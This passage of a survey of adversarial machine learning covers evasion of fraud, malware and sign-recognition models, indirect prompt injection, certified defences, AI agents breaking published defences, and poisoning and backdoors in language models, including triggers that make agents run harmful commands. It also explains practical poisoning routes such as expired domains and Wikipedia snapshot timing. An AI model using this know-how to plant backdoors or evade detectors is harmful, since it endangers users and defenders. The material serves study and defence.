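An attack on a photograph can change any pixel to almost any value, but payment records have rules. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, add these rules to the definition of Δ, so that a change counts only if it is small enough and the altered record is valid. They distinguish four kinds of constraint, which in the fraud example might look like this:

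| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Some fields are fixed | The thief can't rewrite the card's past payments |
| Values have limits | The amount must be above zero |
| Values have types | The country code must be on the official list |
| Fields depend on each other | A card can't have more payments in the past day than in the past week |

An attack that ignores such rules produces invalid records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that an unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 in a field meant to hold the state of a network connection, such as "reset". A schema check would reject that record before it reached the model.

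Models that use tabular data can also be vulnerable to evasion. When Zeng and colleagues ran an ordinary attack on a model of loan defaults and discarded the invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful evasions remained, because the search had produced records that could never exist. When they enforced the rules during the search and let the attacker change only fields that a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3, with the same limit on the size of the changes. These are counts rather than success rates, but the gap shows that filtering the results afterwards can greatly understate a model's vulnerability. On a dataset of online payments, enforcing valid values also produced more usable evasions, but restricting the attacker to controllable fields suppressed them.

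A failed attack can be equally misleading, because a different attack may succeed against the same model. Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack reduced one credit-scoring model's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, while an earlier gradient attack that also obeyed the data's constraints had left it at 68.3%. On network traffic from hijacked computers, where the records had to satisfy 360 constraints, the new attack failed against all five models. Adding a search method that doesn't use gradients reduced accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points more than the gradient attack alone. That largest reduction must have been on the network traffic, because on the other data the gradient attack left every model with less than 96.1% accuracy.

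Even a valid record may be one that no thief could create. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) describes a successful evasion in which the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time changed by about two seconds. A shift of about 2.2 in each of many anonymised features misled the model. These features came from a mathematical transformation of the original payment data. A thief can't set them directly, so the example shows a weakness in the model, but not that anyone could exploit it at a till.

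The changes a thief can make also cost him money. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) measures the size of an attack by this cost. Spending less on a stolen card reduces his profit, and switching to a completely new card costs more than keeping most of the old card's details. In the fraud example, a thief could get almost any card past the detector by spending only $2 on it, but he would make little profit.

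Lunghi and colleagues built these limits into a test with simulated card payments. Their attacker chose details such as the amount, submitted the payment, learned whether the detector had accepted it, and used reinforcement learning to improve the next attempt. The detector combined a learned model with a rule that rejected extreme values. They tried two kinds of model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and a neural network, which missed 18% and 19% of ordinary simulated frauds. These are the average success rates over the attacker's first 300 and first 4,000 attempts:

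| What the attacker couldn't see or control | Random forest, 300 | Random forest, 4,000 | Neural network, 300 | Neural network, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| The customer's history | 32% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| The terminal's history | 12% | 53% | 64% | 91% |
| Both histories | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |

The last row shows the most realistic case. The random forest held up fairly well there, while the neural network failed almost completely. Ordinary test results would not have revealed this difference, because the two models had caught nearly the same share of ordinary fraud.

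The exact percentages probably don't carry over to a real bank, because half the payments in the simulation were fraudulent and the detector didn't change in response to the attack. In the fraud example, 4,000 attempts would be four days' worth of fraud by all thieves combined, but the neural network let through 80% of the first 300.

### Altered malware must still run

Malware detectors pose a similar problem for attackers, because a change that hides a malicious program is useless if it also breaks the program. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, a detector may recognise every working variant of a program, and then no search can find a successful attack.

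Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, argue that earlier studies of Android malware overstated their success because they checked little more than whether the altered app would install and start. Many of those apps no longer did what their makers intended. Scano and colleagues compared each app's activity before and after alteration, and counted the altered app as working only if the two matched. Under this stricter test they still achieved high evasion rates against four detectors, and they roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus products.

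When an attack halves the number of detections, how much protection an operator loses depends on which antivirus product the operator uses. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), which used other attacks, found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted them well, while some other products on VirusTotal missed altered files fairly consistently.

### Physical objects

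An attacker who puts a printed pattern on a road sign can't control the camera's position, the light or the distance. One way to allow for this is to optimise the average result over many simulated views:

maximise the average of L(f(t(*x* + δ)), *y*) over transformations t

Each t is a change such as a rotation, a new distance or different lighting. The resulting pattern may work less well from any one position but should work from more positions.

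Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested printed patches on seven real objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They designed each patch with full knowledge of the image classifier it had to mislead, then photographed the objects from about 300 positions each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in 45% of the photographs, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position:

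| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15–45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | Not reported |

The 66.9% shows that success doesn't simply decline as the angle increases, though the test used only seven objects, so one or two easy targets might account for that result. Researchers often distort a digital picture of the patch and paste it into a photograph instead of photographing a real one. For close views at steep angles, this shortcut predicted a success rate of 60%, but the real patches almost never worked.

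Misleading a classifier on a photograph is also easier than misleading a whole product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published methods of hiding road signs from recognition systems on four commercial car models. They didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they used substitute recognition models to design the patterns that would hide the signs. Only two of the 30 combinations of method, substitute, car and sign worked, a success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks to other recognition models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car model in all three runs, so an attack that fails on most products may still be reliable against one.

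Part of the reason may be that three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it, even if it then disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work every time the car might detect it. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time. Memory also makes it easier to plant a fake sign, because the attack only has to work once. An attack that works 10% of the time at each of ten independent chances has a 65% chance of planting a fake sign.

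### Indirect prompt injection

Language models that read outside text are vulnerable to a related attack called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, so that the model follows the instructions instead of treating them as information. As in evasion, the attacker controls an input and doesn't change the model's parameters. But prompt injection can replace the task the user set, rather than just causing a wrong answer to it. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account, and the user may never see the injected text. The possible harm is greater if the system can read private files and send messages. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as a threat to availability and privacy as well as integrity.

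## Defences against evasion and how they are tested

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against evasion. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs. This combines a minimisation with a maximisation:

minimise over θ: the average over training cases of [max L(f_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ in Δ]

The maximisation in brackets is the attacker's problem from the previous section. The minimisation is ordinary training of the parameters θ, except that it uses the most damaging inputs the attack can find. For small colour photographs, a typical training step goes like this:

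1. Take a batch of labelled images, such as 1,024.
2. Give each image a small random change, then run ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each step moves a colour value by up to 2/255 of its range, and the total change can't exceed 8/255.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using their true labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce this loss, then take the next batch.

In adversarial training, the attack has to be rerun at each training step because a change that misled the model earlier may no longer do so. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that such a step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They use a variant called TRADES, which trains on the original images and adds a penalty when the model gives a different answer for an altered copy. A larger penalty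 usually makes the model more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation, but the model may learn to resist only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained this way with a limit of 12/255 correctly classified 80.2% of unaltered images but 0.0% of images altered by stronger attacks. With a modified one-step method, the figures were 71.1% and 32.1%. Even with a ten-step attack, training for too long can make a model less robust. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after epoch 100 and then fell. Developers therefore need to attack the validation images too, and keep the version of the model that classifies them most accurately.

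### Results on RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank defended image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images a classifier still gets right when an attacker alters each one within a stated limit. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an attack. They use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accept results from stronger ones. These were the leading models as of May 2026:

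| Test images | Largest change to each colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary models have 0.00% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so adversarial training works. But the attack still causes the best CIFAR-10 model to misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

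The record has risen every few years. The 2018 figure comes from an older version of the RobustBench ranking:

| Best robust accuracy by the end of | CIFAR-10 (8/255) | ImageNet (4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 59.7% |

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found no model newer than 2024 in Croce and colleagues' ranking, so the ranking may not reflect recent progress. Bunzel also reports a record robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 for a model called MeanSparse, which Croce and colleagues list at 73.10%. A later attack may explain the difference, because Croce and colleagues record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

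Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more training images, many of them computer-generated. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the current CIFAR-10 leader on 300 million generated images. They estimate that scaling up further would raise robust accuracy to about 90% at most, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

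People's accuracy on attacked images also seems to level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had misled their best model. They estimate that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels, for instance because a "horse" no longer looks like one. The benchmark counts a model as wrong if it agrees with people about such an image, so a perfect score is not a sensible goal. However, the study was small, and attacks on robust models tend to produce images that mislead people more than attacks on ordinary models do.

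### The cost in clean accuracy

The best robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. The ordinary model on RobustBench reaches 94.78%, only about a point more than the robust model, but it is a much smaller network trained on far less data, so comparing the two understates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust.

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. These are the average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

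| Test images | All robust models, against ordinary models of the same or a similar design | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The middle column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost through adversarial training, but it is approximate. For about half the models, Bunzel could find an ordinary accuracy only for a related design, and the published figures come from different training methods.

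Some of this loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable, as Tsipras and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2019. In a simplified version of their argument, a model can use either one strong clue, which is right 90% of the time and which the attacker can't change, or 1,000 weak ones. Each weak clue averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Together the weak clues give the right answer 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can move each of them by 0.2 can reverse the averages and reduce accuracy to 0.1%. A model that relies on the strong clue scores 90% with or without the attack, so the developer has to choose between high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

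This shows that the trade-off can be unavoidable for some data, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. In practice, the trade-off has shrunk. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved by only 3.5 points. Developers can also combine a robust model with an ordinary one, though the operator then has to run both networks. On CIFAR-100, one such combination, MixedNUTS, has a clean accuracy of 83.1%, about eight points above the most robust model, and a robust accuracy only 0.9 points lower.

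A bank could not accept accuracy losses of this size. If adversarial training lowered the fraud detector's accuracy by even 0.1 percentage points, the detector would make 2,400 mistakes a day instead of 1,400.

### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because someone may find a stronger attack. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. One of the best known is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard proof in 2019. It works with any classifier:

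1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify all the noisy copies.
3. Return the most common answer.

If the classifier gives the top answer to a noisy copy with a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is above 50%, then no change with a Euclidean length below R can alter the smoothed answer:

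R = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. Φ⁻¹(90%) is 1.28, so with noise of 0.5 the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and an attack moves the centre of the cloud. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case for the defender is a classifier that gives the top answer only on one side of a flat boundary, and an attack that moves the cloud straight towards that boundary. If 90% of the cloud is on the safe side, the centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. A change of 0.5, which is one standard deviation here, leaves 61% of the cloud on the safe side, so the answer stays the same. At 0.64 the share falls to 50%, and another answer could win.

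The guarantee doesn't make the answer correct. If the classifier confidently labels a cat as a dog, the guarantee can apply to that wrong label. It also doesn't cover a slight rotation, which can change many pixels by a lot. The usual benchmark attacks can also make larger changes than the guarantee covers. For example, changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a total change with a Euclidean length of 1.74.

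The operator also has to estimate the probability *p* from a sample. To be 99.9% sure that *p* is at least 90%, the operator needs about 930 of 1,000 noisy copies to receive the same classification. Even if all 1,000 do, the radius is only 1.23. Each decision takes 1,000 runs of the model. More noise would extend the radius, but it also hides details the classifier needs, so clean accuracy falls.

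Other certified defences use software called a verifier, which calculates limits on the network's output over every permitted input. Verifiers can be wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established ones.

### Why filters, detectors and ensembles failed

Many developers have tried to protect an existing model with fewer resources by cleaning its inputs, rejecting suspicious ones or combining several models, but these defences have often failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later research showed to be ineffective.

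Input filters often fail because they hide the gradient without removing the model's weakness. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 to erase small changes. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect because both round to 0.5, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack fails. But changing the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so the filter enlarges the attacker's change. The attacker can look for such changes by applying the filter as usual but calculating the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged.

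Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and showed how common the problem was. They broke seven or eight defences from a single conference (Talluri counts seven, Carlini and colleagues eight). Researchers then began to design attacks against their own defences, but these attacks were often too weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, many of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks.

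Random filters can also look stronger than they are. In diffusion purification, a generative model cleans the image by adding noise and then removing it, ideally along with the attacker's change. Talluri describes research in which this defence failed once the attackers calculated the gradient correctly through the whole process and tested enough random draws. It still failed when it took a majority vote over several draws. The number of draws matters because an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one success.

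A detector rejects altered inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. An attacker who knows how it works can search for an input that raises the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's score low. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors this way in 2017. An attacker can also target an ensemble by maximising the average loss of its members, and one change often misleads most of them, for the same reason that attacks can transfer between models. MixedNUTS is an ensemble that resists such attacks, but one of its members is already robust.

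*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also get past language models' defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules).

### Rules for a fair test

A fair test begins with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim such as "95% robust" means little, because it could refer to invisible changes or to an attacker who has never seen the model. Testers then design an attack for the specific defence, assuming that the attacker knows how it works. If the defence has a filter, a detector or a random step, the attack must account for each.

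Testers also need to check whether an attack failed only because the gradient was misleading. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed several checks:

| Check | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Compare a one-step attack with an iterated one | The iterated attack succeeds more often |
| Compare a white-box attack with a black-box one | The white-box attack does at least as well |
| Allow larger changes | The attack succeeds more often |
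| Remove the limit altogether | The attack always succeeds |
| Try many random changes within the limit | They find no success where the gradient attack failed |

Any other result suggests that the attack is broken, so its failure isn't evidence that the defence works. Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the defence works either, since a stronger attack may still exist.

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of work, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and colleagues therefore use the same attacks on every model and restrict which defences can enter their benchmark. An eligible model must generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. In their view, defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, unless they come with a proof of robustness.

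The choice of attack greatly affects measured robust accuracy, even for eligible models. One model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had a robust accuracy of 51.3% under a 50-step gradient attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack. According to Talluri, when AutoAttack's inventors tested more than 50 defended models, they measured a lower robust accuracy than before for all but one, often by more than ten points. Late in 2020, four published defences on RobustBench had a robust accuracy below 2%.

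AutoAttack has limits. Talluri cites a newer attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a milder test because AutoAttack reduces nearly all undefended models to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to compare. The same paper cites criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough for a detector to notice them easily. Such a detector would help an operator only if the attacker didn't know about it.

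### Attacks by AI agents

Once someone has written the code for an attack on an image classifier, a computer can run it far more effectively than a person could alter images by hand. Understanding the defence and writing that code has usually required an expert. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this part too. They gave agents the code for 51 defences from published research, along with 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises. An agent broke a defence if it pushed robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues give these final results:

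| Agent | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In an earlier version of the study, one agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran 31 of the 51 research defences in the required form and calculated gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and the agent eventually broke 11. No agent in that version of the study broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old release didn't have. A defence that survived was therefore not necessarily robust, since the agent may have failed to run it.

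The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success isn't a definitive break, since they may not have used each defence's best settings. Published attacks on some of the defences may have been in the agents' training data, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at programming, so they would probably break more of the defences.

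*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) tests agents that audit medical models. Some of these models were adversarially trained against a one-step attack and resisted it better than undefended models did. This is weak evidence of robustness because such training can fail completely against stronger attacks. The audit therefore also includes a black-box attack, which counts the steps needed to reach the model's decision boundary from each of 50 test cases.

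### Natural corruption

Adversarial training doesn't reliably protect a model from accidental damage to its inputs. In heavy artificial fog, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 74.4% of images correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, one adversarially trained model did better than the ordinary one, at 82.8% against 73.5%, but it was also a larger network with more training data. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained model did slightly worse than an ordinary one, at 36.1% against 39.5%.

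Methods designed for natural corruption did much better, scoring 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 67.6% on ImageNet. An operator worried about fog or blur should therefore use one of those methods and test on corrupted images, rather than rely on a high score against attacks.

### Do small changes measure the right threat?

Critics of these benchmarks object that real attackers don't have to keep every change below 8/255. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely, and a thief can cut a payment from $500 to $50. Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to others. Talluri cites a study that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging kind, the models did worse than random guessing.

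The main argument for testing with small changes is that they set a clear minimum standard. The limit is easy to state and check, the correct label rarely changes, and a classifier that fails when nobody can see a difference is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. This argument is good for images, where an attacker may be able to alter every pixel. It is weaker for card payments, because a thief can't make even tiny changes to a card's history but can make large changes to the amount or the shop. A fraud detector's score on a small-change test could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well it resists real attacks.

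The bank could instead define Δ as the set of payments a thief could make. For each known fraud, it would search for the valid variant with the lowest fraud score, label it as fraud and add it to the training data. This should help when the altered payment still differs from honest ones, for example because the thief can't reproduce the cardholder's usual pattern of shops.

Retraining the model won't help much against thieves who imitate supermarket shoppers. After they change tactics, the bank sees 20,200 small supermarket purchases a day, of which 220 are fraudulent. If the model can't tell the fraudulent purchases from the genuine ones, training it to flag them all would catch the 220 frauds but also raise 19,980 false alarms, or about 91 for each fraud.

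## Poisoned training data and backdoors

Unlike evasion, data poisoning changes what the model learns, so it can affect decisions months after the attacker last touched the system. The attacker has to get records into the training data, which is possible in many systems. For example, anyone with a card can add payments to a bank's records, and anyone can post text online that developers later use to train language models.

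Suppose a thief plants 300 records among the 30 million payments that the fraud detector scores in a month, or 0.001% of the data. How much he can achieve with them depends on whether he wants to make the model worse in general, cause one particular error or install a backdoor.

### General damage

Suppose a very simple model learns the average payment at a shop. Honest payments average $50, and an attacker plants payments of $150. If the planted payments make up a share ε of the data, the model learns an average of 50 + 100ε dollars. At 1%, the estimate is off by $1 and the mean squared error on honest payments rises by 1. At 2%, it is off by $2 and the mean squared error rises by 4. At 0.001%, it is off by a tenth of a cent.

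Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that the same pattern holds for any model whose loss is smooth enough and has a clear minimum:

change in parameters ≈ −ε · H⁻¹g

extra error on clean data ≈ ½ε² · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

Here g is the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and the clean loss at the clean model's parameters. H is the curvature of the training loss, and G is the curvature of the test error. Halving the poisoned share therefore cuts the damage to a quarter.

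Real language models don't follow this rule exactly. When Halder and colleagues trained some on partly corrupted text, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training length. They hypothesize that this happens because rare examples carry much of the signal. An attacker still needs a lot of data to do general damage, and an ordinary test will reveal the damage once it is large enough to matter.

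### One targeted error

An attacker who wants only one wrong answer needs far less data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this on a model that learns to match images with captions. They replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images (0.00025%) in their own copy of the LAION-400M dataset and left the captions unchanged. The trained model mislabeled a chosen image as they intended in 60% of attempts. A similar attack made a safety filter treat a chosen image as indecent in more than 90% of attempts.

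This kind of attack works because the planted records all concern one small group of inputs that has few legitimate records. For example, a thief could make 300 legitimate payments at one obscure shop to teach the detector that large purchases there are safe. The error would eventually correct itself, because frauds at that shop would be labeled after 60 days.

### How a backdoor forms

With a backdoor, an attacker can make the model err whenever he likes. Suppose a thief uses his own cards for 300 suspicious-looking payments, each with an unusual code in the order reference. He never disputes them, so the bank labels them legitimate. The labels are correct, so checking them won't reveal the attack.

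Imagine that the detector adds up its evidence into a score, as in the earlier example, and that the code has its own weight *w*. The input *x* is 1 if the code is present and 0 if it isn't. The other evidence gives the planted payments a score of 3, or a fraud probability of 95%. For each payment, the gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is:

(*p* − *y*) · *x*

Here *p* is the predicted fraud probability, and *y* is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. Each planted payment has a gradient of 0.95, which pushes *w* down. The other 29,999,700 payments have *x* = 0, so they don't affect *w*. Training can keep lowering *w* until the model fits the planted payments. At *w* = −8 their score is −5 and their fraud probability is 0.7%. The thief can now put the code on purchases made with stolen cards.

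This also suggests why the number of planted records can matter more than their share. Adding honest payments dilutes the average gradient but doesn't push *w* back up. A penalty on large weights would push *w* back toward zero, but it would also weaken what the model learns from other rare clues.

A neural network usually has no single weight for the trigger, but it can learn an internal feature that serves the same function. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly without controlling the switch, but suppressing certain other features stopped the models from switching.

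*Lethe* (2025) distinguishes between triggers that are fixed phrases, sets of phrases that must all appear together, and hidden conditions such as a topic or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions research in which the trigger was fine-tuning, so the model behaved badly only after a customer had adapted it.

### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

A payment without the code gets almost the same score as it would from a clean model, so accuracy, recall and precision hardly change. If the bank sets aside 1% of the month's payments for testing, the test set will contain about three planted ones. These are labelled "legitimate", and the backdoored model classifies them that way, so the backdoor slightly improves the test results.

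Backdoored language models often respond to inputs that are only close to the trigger, which can make the trigger easier to guess. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments of a trigger can activate a backdoor at high rates. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered and that some other words also worked. Guessing an exact eight-letter trigger is hopeless, since there are about 209 billion possible strings. If one particular three-letter fragment were enough, a tester would have to try at most 17,576 strings, but would still need to recognise the bad behaviour.

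### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million, more than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text.

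Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. In the main experiments, they gave each model about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the larger models saw much more clean text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
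|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text the model generated. Perplexity is high for gibberish, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

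Souly and colleagues also tested a different behaviour by continuing to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

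Anthropic limits its claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as producing gibberish, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents can make a commercial chatbot dangerous. More complicated behaviour may take more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the pattern could change at larger sizes. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

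### Getting poisoned documents into the data

Carlini and colleagues described two ways to poison large public datasets, which suggests that an attacker could place 250 documents in one. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the images separately. Some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different images. For $60 a year, someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or a similar collection. The researchers bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

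Their other method targets the regularly published copies of Wikipedia. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a copy preserves whatever is on the page when the copying software reaches it. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict that moment to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in the English copy, though limits on editing would probably prevent an attack of that size. They searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none.

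Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a less selective method, which is to post comments on ordinary websites. They simulated it on stored web pages, without posting anything on real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, the comments survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters:

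0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which automated posting makes feasible. The estimate depends on one publicly documented set of filters, and a company with stricter filters would admit fewer pages.

### Surviving later training

Graf and colleagues also tested how long the effects last. They trained models on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After the same clean fine-tuning, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones.

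Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report a more worrying result. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text of three models, then used three stages of clean training to turn each into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. They tried two triggers, one that can occur in a user's normal work and one that is a rare string the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. This is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command:

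| Parameters | Trigger from normal work | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure is the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, so the success rate of a single attempt may be much lower. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce it. But an agent with many users makes many attempts, and one success can be enough for the attacker. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command at most 0.06% of the time, and their scores on general tests matched those of clean models.

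In this study, a poisoned share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document study. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So the two studies together don't show that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful action that lasts.

The company preference faded in larger models, while this backdoor grew stronger. One plausible reason is that clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can overwrite a general preference, but few or no examples that contradict the backdoor. Fine-tuning would therefore do little to change the parameters that produce the backdoor.

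### Medical misinformation

Poisoned text can do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical claims made the model more likely to give harmful answers. For a training set of 100 billion tokens, this took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate with another language model. Harmful content rose by only 4.8%, but standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the harm, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones.

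Alber and colleagues proposed checking answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content in their tests. It may reject true claims that the database lacks, such as correct answers about new treatments.

### Poisoning as protest

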